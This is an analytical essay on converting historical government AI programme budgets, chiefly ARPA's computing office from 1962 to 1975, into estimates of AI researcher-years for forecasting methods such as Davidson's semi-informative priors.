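# Government AI programme budgets, 1960 to 2000, as a measure of research effort

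## The programmes and the question asked of their budgets

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and engineers met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, paid for the workshop together with the participants' employers. From the early 1960s, governments paid for much of the research that followed. Between 1960 and 2000 their money came chiefly through six channels: the computing office of the US defence research agency ARPA (called DARPA from 1972), DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, Japan's Fifth Generation project, Britain's Alvey programme, the European Community's ESPRIT programme, and the institutes of Soviet cybernetics. The budgets of these programmes are among the few records of AI research that go back so far. They are relevant to some AI forecasters,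 who ask how much work people have already put into AI.

### Why forecasters count past effort

Counting calendar years is the simplest way to measure past research effort, but it gives 1957, when AI consisted of a few small projects, the same weight as 1987, in the middle of an international boom. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued that money, computing power, and researchers' working years, adjusted for quality, matter more than calendar years. Forecasting from these inputs requires knowing how much of each it took to produce the progress so far. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017), a page from a project that gathers evidence on the future of AI, gives much the same reason for collecting funding data.

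Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used inputs of this kind to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should expect if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that AGI had not yet been developed. The forecast therefore sets aside how AI works and how close it seems to the goal.

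Davidson treats each unit of past effort as a failed trial and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from past results alone. After N trials, all failures, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(N + 2). With one trial per calendar year, the 64 years to 2020 give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. Davidson rejects this as too high. The research group Epoch AI explains why in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022): by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of success within one year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore starts from a much lower chance, based on other ambitious technologies. In the preferred version, a starting chance of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n failures. A starting chance of 1/300 becomes 1/364 after 64 years, and the chance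 of AGI by 2036 comes to about 4%.

Davidson brings researchers into the calculation by redefining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years since the field began. A *researcher-year* is one researcher working full time on research for one year, so two people working half time for a year make one. Doubling the total always counts as about 70 trials, whether it goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

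The percentage comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ. Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers at work, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. If φ is below 1, as Jones argued from the record of twentieth-century research, A grows roughly as a fixed power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in that total raises A by a roughly constant percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of reaching AGI. This assumption is open to doubt, and Davidson mentions a rival view in which equal absolute increases in A have equal chances.

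Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when researcher-years replace calendar years, because Davidson took AI research to be growing at about 11% a year, against 4.3% for US research as a whole. The evidence for the 11% is weak. Davidson found no source that gave the growth in AI researchers directly, and substitutes such as conference attendance and numbers of papers implied anything from 3% to 21% a year. Davidson chose the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over roughly the two decades before 2019 and applied that rate back to 1956. The forecast therefore relies on extrapolation for the field's first forty years, most of which government budgets cover.

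A count of research effort leaves out what AI systems can already do. Epoch AI lists this among the method's main weaknesses, and evidence of those capabilities has weighed more heavily since 2021. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates of when AGI will arrive had moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, with several central estimates now in the 2030s. They value Davidson's method less for its particular outputs than as an outside check, because forecasts based on the details of present AI may all share the same errors, whereas Davidson draws on the broader record of technology. That seems fair. A count of researcher-years is a poor guide to the date of AGI by itself, but it is still needed for that check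 and for estimating how much progress a given amount of AI research used to produce.

### Why budgets and not a headcount

A direct count of researchers would measure research effort better than any estimate based on money, but no staff survey covers the whole period from 1960 to 2000, and partial counts vary widely. Muehlhauser and Sinick found about 7,000 members in one professional society for computational intelligence, a little over 1,000 in another society's AI group, and about 260,000 authors under "artificial intelligence" in Microsoft's database of academic papers. These counts can't be converted into researcher-years, because a society member may do no research and an author may have written only one paper.

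Publication counts at least cover the right decades. In the same database, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. But papers are a product of research, and the work behind each one varies with the subject, the number of authors and the pressure to publish. Muehlhauser and Sinick judged their data too thin for a robust conclusion.

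Modern measurements of government AI spending begin too late to cover 1960 to 2000. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, describes one by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles research statistics. They estimated the AI content of research funded by 13 agencies in eight countries, starting in 2001. Budgets are available for earlier decades because governments have to account for the money they approve, but they are unlikely to be tidy. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) tried to trace just five recent years of US federal spending on AI research and complained that there was no standardised, timely and accurate reporting.

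### Six programmes and one rivalry

A programme's *headline figure* is the sum the public associates with it, regardless of what the programme later spent. Four of the six programmes have one.

| Programme | Country and dates | Paymaster | Headline figure | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) | United States, 1962–1986 | ARPA, later DARPA (Department of Defense) | None | Advanced computing, especially for military command and control |
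| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States, 1983–1993 | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence for military use, with the chips and computers to support it |
| Fifth Generation Computer Systems | Japan, 1982–1992 | Ministry of International Trade and Industry | Over ¥50 billion | Radically new computers for the 1990s |
| Alvey Programme | Britain, from 1983, planned for five years | Government departments and participating firms | £350 million | Joint research by firms and universities in advanced information technology |
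| ESPRIT | European Community, 1984–1998 | European Commission and participants | 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) for the first phase | Joint research across borders in information technology |
| Soviet cybernetics | Soviet Union, from about 1960 | Soviet state | None | Automatic control and planning, in the economy above all |

IPTO has no headline figure in the table because AI was only one of the things it funded. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the office turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large field, and its parent agency supplied most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

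The four programmes of the 1980s are linked, and Japan's came first. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). Foreign governments had sent delegations to the Fifth Generation conference, and according to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, they concluded that Japan had found a better way to organise industrial research and might come to lead the world in computer products. The European Commission responded with ESPRIT and Britain with Alvey. A report on the project's success has some interest in making it look influential, but Luke Georghiou, who helped to write the official evaluation of Alvey, also describes the British programme as a response to Japan. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, names ESPRIT, Alvey and another American project, MCC, as answers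 to what was then called "Japan's challenge".

Japan's Fifth Generation project seems to have made the American Strategic Computing programme more urgent, and perhaps added to its budget, but the idea does not seem to have come from Japan. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, writes that the United States followed Japan's lead, while Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that DARPA had its own motives. In the summer of 1981, before Japan's announcement, a panel of civilian advisers to the Pentagon had already ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s, and DARPA wanted much faster computers in any case. Japan's project then helped DARPA sell the plan to politicians who were already inclined to support it.

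Readers should treat the budgets with caution because officials in this rivalry, competing for funds and national prestige, had reason to announce large round numbers. Salisbury remarks of big science projects that "the larger the price tag, the more selling goes on".

### From money to researcher-years

Anyone who infers an amount of AI research from these budgets relies on an argument with five premises.

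1. The programme spent the sum that its government published.
2. One can separate the part of the money that went to AI.
3. One knows what a researcher-year cost.
4. One can add up the programmes without leaving gaps or counting anything twice.
5. The total stands in a known relation to all the AI research that people did.

The following sections test each premise on the programmes where it is least likely to hold. The first three premises supply the inputs to a simple calculation, which multiplies the money spent by the share that went to AI and divides the result by the cost of a researcher-year. An error of a factor of two in any of these inputs therefore doubles or halves the answer.

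A published sum can be the amount planned, promised or paid, and later writers do not always distinguish these. The National Research Council describes Strategic Computing's billion dollars as a commitment over a planned ten years, while Salisbury says DARPA spent a little over a billion. Alvey's £350 million poses a different problem because it includes contributions from firms, which do not appear in the government's accounts.

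Separating out the AI money requires an *AI share*, the fraction of a programme's spending that went to AI work under a stated definition. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing that definition. J.C.R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, used "artificial intelligence" broadly enough to include computer graphics, while many engineers who worked on machine intelligence with statistical methods did not think of themselves as AI researchers. Much of ARPA's AI money also went to larger projects, such as Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was mainly about letting many people share one computer. Even a budget line that names AI can include other work. Georghiou notes that Alvey's AI line, called Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems (IKBS), included work on computer architecture that was in effect a separate sub-programme.

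Estimating how many researchers a budget supported means dividing it by the full cost of keeping a researcher at work, which is well above a salary. Economists deliberately divide by a salary instead. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) measures research effort by an "effective number of researchers". Clancy, in a review of the debate for the OECD with the same title, explains that this number is research spending divided by scientists' wages, and warns that it is not a headcount, because research money also buys equipment and materials. The warning applies with some force to AI in the 1960s, when a laboratory could hardly work without an expensive computer.

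Adding these budgets together is difficult because some overlap and some public funding is missing. DARPA funded Strategic Computing, so adding that programme's budget to DARPA's whole computing budget counts it twice. A British laboratory could hold an Alvey grant and an ESPRIT grant at the same time and list the same staff under both. The gaps may be larger than the overlaps. In the United States alone, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA also paid for AI, and AI Impacts lists public funding outside the United States among its notable missing data.

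The last premise extends the argument to AI research that governments did not fund, and what it requires depends on how the budgets are used. To estimate the world's total researcher-years, one needs to know what fraction of AI research these governments paid for. Davidson's method uses only percentage growth, so it requires only that this fraction stayed constant. The American record makes that hard to believe. Bell Laboratories and IBM supported the earliest AI work, but IBM then lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for the field. Private money returned in the 1980s, when investors and large companies invested heavily in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). The National Research Council credits Strategic Computing with attracting much of that money. Government budgets therefore probably understate how fast AI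 research grew in the early 1980s, even though the budgets themselves were rising steeply.

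## How money is converted into researcher-years

The whole conversion fits on one line:

researcher-years = headline figure × fraction spent × AI share ÷ full cost per researcher-year

The *fraction spent* is the share of the headline figure that the programme and its partners paid out. It corrects for budgets that governments later cut and contributions that firms promised but never made. The *full cost per researcher-year* is total research spending divided by researcher-years, so it includes salary, overhead, support staff, equipment and travel.

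The fraction spent and the AI share differ from programme to programme. The full cost of a researcher-year depends mainly on the year and the kind of laboratory, and American statistics give rough figures for most of the period. For Japan, Britain and the European Community, one can compare these figures with the costs per head implied by their own programmes.

### Counting overhead once

Salaries lead to the same answer by another route:

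researcher-years = AI spending × labour share ÷ average salary

AI spending here means the headline figure times the fraction spent times the AI share. The *labour share* is the fraction of research spending that goes to researchers' pay. The number of researcher-years can be calculated as AI spending divided by the full cost of a researcher-year, or as AI spending times the labour share, divided by the average salary. The two formulas agree because the full cost of a researcher-year equals the average salary divided by the labour share. If researchers earn $50,000 and their pay makes up 40% of spending, the full cost is $125,000, and $1 million pays for eight researcher-years by either formula.

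Dividing only the labour share of a budget by the full cost of a researcher-year gives too low a figure, because it subtracts non-wage costs from the budget and then counts them again in the cost per researcher. *Research and Development in Industry* (Wolfe 1996) reports a National Science Foundation survey of American companies, which in 1993 spent $154,814 on research and development for each scientist or engineer doing it. Wages took 42.3% of this, materials and supplies 16.4%, and overhead and other costs 41.3%. At that rate, $1 million bought about 6.5 researcher-years. Dividing only the 42.3% spent on wages by $154,814 gives 2.7. The error is larger where wages are a smaller share of spending. For aircraft and missile companies, where wages were 30.8%, the result would be less than a third of the correct figure.

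The salary formula uses Wolfe's wage figure, which is for R&D personnel in general and would include technicians and assistants. Dividing all of that pay by a scientist's salary overstates the number of scientists. The full-cost formula avoids this problem because it needs no salary figure, so it is the better choice for old budgets.

### Who counts as a researcher

Most countries take their definitions from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to research statistics. National statisticians wrote it for their own use, according to the OECD's *Main Definitions and Conventions for the Measurement of Research and Experimental Development* (1994), a summary of the edition in force in the 1990s.

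The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* divides the people who carry out R&D into researchers (highly trained scientists and engineers), technicians, and supporting staff who contribute directly to projects. Only researchers count towards researcher-years, but the full cost includes the pay of technicians and supporting staff.

The manual also distinguishes a head count from a count in *full-time equivalents*, which adds up the fractions of their time that people spend on research. A professor who spends 40% of the year on research counts as one person in a head count and 0.4 in full-time equivalents. Researcher-years are counted in full-time equivalents, and international bodies still use that unit. For example, UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which describes an indicator for the United Nations' development goals, measures each country's researchers in full-time equivalents per million inhabitants.

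The NSF's industrial survey also uses full-time equivalents, but it counts engineers who design and test prototypes as well as people doing research in the narrower sense. This breadth is probably an advantage for government AI programmes, since much of their money went into building systems.

### Funders and performers report different sums

Research spending can be measured from *funder-reported* figures, which come from the body that pays, or from *performer-reported* figures, which come from the laboratory or firm that does the work. Most countries rely chiefly on performer-reported figures for their national totals, as international guidelines recommend. Histories of AI programmes mostly give funder-reported figures, and in the United States the two have differed for decades.

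The official statistical table *Discrepancy between federal R&D support, as reported by performers and federal agencies* shows that performers reported $52.6 billion of federally funded R&D in 1985, while agencies reported $48.4 billion. Most of the gap came from industry, where companies reported $25.3 billion, 17% more than the $21.7 billion agencies reported. In 1980 the totals had almost matched, at $30.0 billion from performers and $29.8 billion from agencies.

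According to the National Science Board's *Tracking R&D Expenditures* (2018), performers reported 6% to 9% more than agencies in the mid to late 1980s, but from 1989 agencies reported more than performers. GAO (2001), the US Congress's auditor, examined a gap of $5 billion for 1998, when agencies reported about $72 billion and performers about $67 billion. By 2007 agencies reported almost $21 billion more than performers, a gap equal to 16% of the agencies' total.

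GAO attributed the 1998 gap mainly to differences in what agencies and performers report. Agencies report obligations, the sums they commit by contract, for the government's fiscal year, while performers report expenditures, the sums they pay out, for the calendar year. But the National Science Board found that putting both on the same calendar removes little of the gap, and that several investigations have reached no conclusive explanation. The National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) shows that the gap also depends on which government figure is used. For fiscal 2001, the performers' total was $7.3 billion below the agencies' obligations and $14.1 billion below their budget authority, the money Congress had allowed them to commit.

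The delay between committing money and spending it matters a good deal in a single year's figures but much less over a programme's life. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Federal R&D Resources 1960-1973* (1973), a trade body's compilation of government statistics, lists both federal obligations and expenditures. Expenditures were 12% below obligations in 1963, when budgets were rising fast, but less than 3% below for 1960 to 1972 as a whole. A ten-year total is thus a safer basis for researcher-years than any single annual budget.

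The costs per researcher in NSF's survey come from the organisations that perform the research, whereas budget figures come from the agencies that fund it. Dividing an agency's budget by these costs therefore combines two different kinds of report, which probably makes the estimate of researcher-years somewhat too low for the mid-1980s. An error of 9%, or even 17%, is tolerable because the AI share is more uncertain than that. The method would not be acceptable for recent years, when the two kinds of report differ much more. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) shows that for 2015 agencies reported $47.5 billion of R&D funding for business, while businesses reported only $19.5 billion.

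### What a researcher-year cost, 1965 to 1995

NSF statisticians calculated the cost per scientist or engineer by dividing a year's R&D spending by the average number of full-time-equivalent R&D scientists and engineers employed that January and the next. In 1985 American industry spent $84.2 billion and employed about 647,000 of them, which gives $130,200 each. The NSF figure for 1970, as reproduced by the Aerospace Industries Association, was $48,300.

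Almost all of that rise was inflation. Wolfe lists industrial R&D in both current and 1987 dollars, and the ratio between them serves as a price index. In 1987 dollars, a researcher-year cost about $137,000 in 1970 and $138,000 in 1985, so it is reasonable to estimate the costs for 1965 and 1975 by adjusting the 1970 figures for inflation alone. The method is not exact, since the real cost had fallen to about $125,000 by 1993. The 1995 estimates for industry therefore start from the 1993 figures and add 5% for two years of inflation.

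| Year | Low: university laboratory | Average of US industry | High: aircraft and missile company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $28,000 | $39,000 | $50,000 |
| 1975 | $49,000 | $68,000 | $87,000 |
| 1985 | $95,000 | $130,000 | $162,000 |
| 1995 | $130,000 | $163,000 | $193,000 |

The high column represents defence contractors, but it overstates the cost per researcher at many of them. In 1970, research funded by the Defense Department cost $64,300 per scientist or engineer in aircraft and missile companies, $45,500 in electrical equipment and communication companies, and $39,600 in machinery companies, a group that included computer makers. The extra cost in aerospace probably reflects the prototypes and test facilities that such work needs. The high figure suits AI research that ended in a vehicle or an aircraft, but the industrial average is a better guess for a contractor writing software.

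The low column is weaker because the survey covers companies but not universities. As a stand-in, it uses the survey's 1985 figure for nonmanufacturing companies, $94,600, adjusted for prices in the other years. These companies included commercial research and computing firms, whose work was closer to a university AI laboratory's than factory work was. The stand-in is least reliable for 1995, because by 1993 the survey covered more service industries and the nonmanufacturing figure had risen to $161,631, above the average for all industry. For 1965, the adjusted figure of $28,000 may be too low for a laboratory that had to buy its own computer.

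Spending per researcher varied far more among individual employers than these columns show. The four companies with the largest research programmes spent $225,800 per researcher in 1985, while companies with fewer than 500 employees spent $55,000 in 1984. Figures for narrow categories can also mislead. Among makers of computers and office machines, the industry closest to AI, the cost per researcher apparently fell from $173,012 in 1992 to $96,699 in 1993. The actual cost is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. The survey's staff assigned each company to a single industry, so a few large companies changing category could produce such a drop.

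### Graduate students

For a university, counting graduate students or leaving them out can change the number of researcher-years more than choosing between the low and high columns. The Frascati Manual treats doctoral students who do research as researchers. Another reason to include them is that the American survey counts anyone in a company whose scientific or engineering work requires knowledge equivalent to a four-year degree, and graduate students already have that degree.

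An AI group that spent $1 million in 1985 might have had five full-time staff researchers and ten doctoral students who each spent half their time on research. Counting only the staff gives five researcher-years at $200,000 each, while including the students gives ten at $100,000 each.

The low column applies to a count that includes students, because it comes from companies that counted their junior staff. A count that excludes students needs a higher cost per researcher-year, about twice as high for a group like this one. Dividing the budget by $95,000 and then adding the students would count them twice.

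### A grant of $1 million in 1985

Suppose that in 1985 an agency announces a grant of $1 million for computer vision and a new parallel computer to run it on. The laboratory spends 90% of the money. Half of that goes to vision research, which counts as AI, and half to the computer, which does not. AI spending is then $1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 = $450,000.

At the industrial average of $130,000 per researcher-year, the grant bought about 3.5 researcher-years of AI. At the university cost it bought 4.7, and at the aerospace cost 2.8. Dividing the full $1 million by $130,000, without adjusting for the fraction spent or the AI share, would give 7.7.

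Choosing a different laboratory changes this estimate by a factor of 1.7, and counting the parallel computer as AI would double it. Although the numbers are invented, an effect of this size is realistic, because AI programmes of the 1980s did pay for new computer architectures, and people disagreed about whether that work was AI.

### Dividing by a wage instead

Economists calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by a wage, so the result depends on which wage they use. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that average was $35,000 in 1985, a round number for illustration, the $450,000 of AI spending would equal about 13 effective researchers, compared with 3.5 researcher-years at full cost.

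The larger number correctly measures how many graduates the money could have hired if it had bought nothing else. It differs from a head count in two ways. First, equipment counts as research effort, so a laboratory that spends $70,000 on a computer adds two effective researchers without hiring anyone. Second, researchers count according to their pay, so a doctoral student on a small stipend counts for a fraction of a professor. If a field hires its best people first and less able people later at lower salaries, the later recruits add less to this total than they would to a head count.

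The reason for dividing spending by a wage rather than a price index comes from growth theory. As an economy becomes richer, researchers' pay rises, so research spending rises even if the same proportion of people do research. Correcting for prices alone would make this look like growing research effort. Dividing by pay converts the money into researcher-years.

The better measure for AI forecasting depends on the question. Comparing past effort with the number of researchers at work today requires researcher-years, because an effective number of researchers would overstate the past total several times over. Davidson's method uses only percentage growth, which is the same for both measures as long as the full cost of a researcher rises at the same rate as graduates' pay. Effective numbers may suit AI better, since computers were among the main inputs to its progress and a head count doesn't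 include them.

Dividing research spending by graduates' average income may overstate the growth in research effort, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, so average income would understate the rise in pay for a graduate of fixed ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with national income per person instead and got similar results.

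Estimates of research effort can depend heavily on which spending is included. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports an 18-fold rise in research effort on computer chips between 1971 and 2014. Counting more or less of each firm's spending gave rises from 8-fold to 26-fold for the whole industry, and the rise for Intel alone was 347-fold. One method scaled each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Measuring AI research in a government programme similarly requires an estimate of the share of its budget spent on AI, which is likely to be at least as uncertain.

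### When the money goes into higher pay

All these methods assume that more money means more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that a good part of the extra money only makes existing research more expensive. Scientists take years to train, so when a government suddenly spends more, employers bid against each other for the same people and pay rises. Goolsbee used a large official survey of American households and found that federal R&D spending raised scientific pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the study, adds electrical engineering, which is closer to AI.

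Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If the estimate of 3.5 researcher-years for the hypothetical grant is too high by the same proportion, the correct figure would be between 2.3 and 2.7.

The full cost of a researcher-year in 1985 already includes any pay rises that government spending had caused by then, so dividing spending by it gives the research that people did with the money, and the count needs no further reduction. Goolsbee's correction applies when estimating the research that would not have happened otherwise, since some of the people on the grant would have been doing research elsewhere. It also applies to effective numbers, because if government money pushes up scientists' pay faster than the pay of other graduates, dividing by the pay of all graduates makes the rise look like extra effort.

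Goolsbee's premise that most R&D spending goes to salaries for R&D workers also looks too strong for industry, since Wolfe puts their wages at 42.3% of companies' R&D costs in 1993. Some of the overhead was presumably pay as well, but for administrators and other staff, who are easier to hire than physicists. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, considered the resulting policy question of whether governments should help to train more scientists instead of bidding for existing ones.

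Goolsbee also argued that higher pay crowds out private research, because firms without government contracts must pay it too. Later evidence suggests that government funding increases private research instead. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared government and private R&D across industries in OECD countries and across French firms. They relied on changes in defence research budgets because governments might favour industries that are already growing, and defence budgets are less likely to follow an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm by 5% to 6%.

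That extra spending could still have gone to higher pay. The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that a check of wages and employment showed that firms did hire more R&D staff. Pay may have risen, as Goolsbee found, but private research seems to have grown too. If AI followed the same pattern, government programmes led firms to hire researchers whose work does not appear in the government's accounts.

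## Finding the AI share of ARPA's computing budget, 1962 to 1983

IPTO, ARPA's computing office, had no budget line for AI until about 1969. AI's share for this period has to be estimated from the office's total budget, the division of one large contract at MIT, and the cost of one speech recognition programme. These figures suggest a share of about 20% under a narrow definition of AI and about 50% under a broad one.

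### Large grants to a few centres

ARPA's first major contract for computing research went to the System Development Corporation, a spin-off of the RAND Corporation, for work on military command and control. J.C.R. Licklider moved the emphasis to universities, above all MIT, and to more basic research. He and the next two directors gave large sums to a few centres and left researchers mostly free to choose their own problems.

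MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology were the first two AI centres. Stanford became the third after John McCarthy, a founder of MIT's AI project, moved there in 1963. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract-research organisation nearby, opened an AI centre in 1966. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system with these four at the top and nine universities below them, including Rutgers, Maryland and Texas.

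ARPA worked on a much larger scale than the researchers were used to. Until the early 1960s, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research had paid for most of Carnegie's AI work, which stayed small. Allen Newell, who did some of that work, wrote in 1984 that ARPA's effort "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

Block grants leave a poor record of what the money bought. The centres trained graduate students and built computer systems as well as doing AI, and people moved easily between problems. Licklider's broad use of the term "AI" makes it even harder to separate AI spending from the rest. The historians Norberg and O'Neill, quoted by the National Research Council, list problem solving, natural language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, graphics and "intelligent automata" among the AI work he supported. He treated all of it as part of a general charter for computers, command and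 control. Counting only the early contracts with "artificial intelligence" in their titles would therefore miss most of the AI work.

### The office's budget by year

The table gives the recorded sums, in current dollars, that ARPA asked Congress for under the heading of information processing. Fiscal years at the time ran from July to June, so fiscal 1964 began in July 1963.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Events that affect the AI share |
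|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 13 | First full year of Project MAC at MIT |
| 1965 | 14 | IPTO raises Stanford's allocation during 1965 |
| 1966 | 19 | SRI opens its AI centre during 1966 |
| 1967 | 18 | Work under way on ILLIAC IV, a very large parallel computer |
| 1968 | 19 | |
| 1969 | 25 | |
| 1970 | 26 | Formal AI programme; Mansfield Amendment |
| 1971 | 27 | More than $10 million for ILLIAC IV and the ARPANET |
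| 1972 | 32 | Speech Understanding Research begins |
| 1973 | 39 | |
| 1974 | 44 | Total now includes some command-and-control technology |
| 1975 | 43 | |

The computing requests add up to $319 million. Congress gave ARPA less than it asked for every year in this period, appropriating about 95% of what the agency requested overall and 88% in the lowest year, 1973. Applying the 95% to computing gives about $303 million. This is an estimate, because Congress and ARPA did not necessarily cut every office equally. In 1967 the computing budget was about $15 million, well below the $18 million requested, but by 1970 it was close to the request.

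An appropriation is also a poor guide to the work done in the same year. ARPA's whole budget fell from $274 million in fiscal 1966 to $249 million in fiscal 1968, but spending under its contracts rose from $267 million to $284 million because contractors were still using money from earlier years. In the early 1970s ARPA cut back the advance funding it gave universities and ran down its other reserves, which released perhaps $65 million a year for new work on top of appropriations of about $200 million. These timing differences were smaller in computing than in some other fields because IPTO didn't pay its universities as far in advance.

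A larger problem is that the office's total grew mainly for reasons unconnected with AI. Almost all the growth of the late 1960s came from ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer designed at the University of Illinois, and the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. ILLIAC IV had received over $24 million by late 1969. By the end of 1974 its expected cost was $27 million, for a machine with a quarter of the processors originally planned. The AI share therefore needs checking at several dates, because applying the 1965 share to the 1971 budget would count part of the spending on these two projects as growth in AI.

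### Where AI ended and computing began

Project MAC is the only large contract of the 1960s with a recorded split between AI and other work. According to the National Research Council, it spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or about $770,000, on AI, with few specific objectives. Another figure for the project's early years is $3 million, which would raise the AI share to about $1 million if the same fraction applied. The fraction probably fell later in the decade, when Project MAC focused increasingly on Multics, an expensive second time-sharing system.

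Most of the other two-thirds went to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. A narrow definition of AI should exclude it, because MIT's first large time-sharing system served the university's researchers in every field, and by the early 1970s time-sharing had become a major part of the computer industry. The case for including it is that AI programmers needed long sessions at a machine, and their demands advanced computing in general. For example, McCarthy's programming language LISP required automatic memory management, which later languages adopted. But the same reasoning would also justify including the ARPANET, which AI laboratories also used.

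Graphics is harder to classify, because in the 1960s it and AI both dealt with shapes and scenes inside a computer. The two have since become separate fields. The narrow definition used here excludes graphics and devices for drawing on a screen, because a program can draw a picture without interpreting it. It includes computer vision and hand-eye coordination, because a robot has to work out what its camera sees before it can pick up a block.

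Computers that AI laboratories bought for themselves count as AI spending under either definition, because the full cost per researcher-year already includes them. In 1965, for example, IPTO gave Stanford enough extra money to improve its computing equipment and start five large AI projects, and the full amount counts as AI spending.

This treatment works only while equipment is a normal part of a laboratory's costs, because a single machine can take up most of a research budget. In 1949, according to the National Research Council, MIT's Whirlwind computer took nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics research. Dividing that budget by the cost of a mathematician would have greatly overstated the number of mathematicians. Including ILLIAC IV would distort a count of AI researchers in the same way. Both definitions exclude it because it was a general-purpose supercomputer.

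### A budget line for AI

Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969 and set up a formal AI programme with subprogrammes and its own budget line. Managers now had to justify AI to the Pentagon and Congress, and they asked researchers for interim reports and more tangible results. The National Research Council describes the budget line but gives no amounts for it. Even if the amounts were known, they would measure spending on what ARPA chose to call AI when it had to defend its budget, which may differ from what the laboratories did.

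Congress added to the pressure in November 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". After one year Congress relaxed this to a "potential" relationship, and a year later it dropped the requirement.

There is little evidence in the figures that the amendment cut off AI's money, despite its reputation for doing so. The Pentagon found that about 4% of its research projects failed the amendment's test, none of them ARPA's. ARPA's funding requests for computing rose from $26 million in fiscal 1970 to $32 million in fiscal 1972. The National Research Council reports that AI funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not fall much.

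The effect on the research was probably greater. Managers became wary of work without an obvious military use, and the Pentagon moved several basic research programmes in computer science to the National Science Foundation. A count based on ARPA's budget would show these transfers as a loss of research, although some of the same people presumably continued their work under a different sponsor.

The new demands also took up researchers' time. One IPTO contractor complained of losing "almost a solid year" to writing one proposal after another. ARPA's contracts paid for that time as research, so it counts towards researcher-years even though it produced no research. A researcher-year in the early 1970s may therefore represent somewhat less research than one in 1965.

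### Speech Understanding Research

The best-recorded AI spending in this period was on Speech Understanding Research, which Roberts started in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a few speakers in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a further five years.

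The main contractors were Carnegie, SRI, the System Development Corporation, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Carnegie's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but people at DARPA disagreed about whether the tests were fair. The agency ended the programme in 1976, without the planned second five years. The $15 million is therefore a commitment for the first phase only, and an estimate based on Roberts's ten-year plan would be twice as high.

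In 1975 a researcher-year cost an average of $49,000 in a university laboratory and $68,000 in industry, so $3 million paid for 44 to 61 researcher-years annually. Divided among five main groups, that is about 9 to 12 people each, or slightly fewer after allowing for some smaller contracts. Teams of that size seem reasonable for building a complete speech system in five years, so the assumed costs are at least not wildly wrong.

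Even in this programme, it is not clear what should count as AI. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie, built a system called DRAGON that used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for finding the most likely sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds. It contained no grammar or store of expert knowledge, and most AI researchers at Carnegie approached the problem differently. A later account quoted by the National Research Council describes the system as "Nothing but numbers". Yet the leading commercial speech program of the late 1990s descended from DRAGON.

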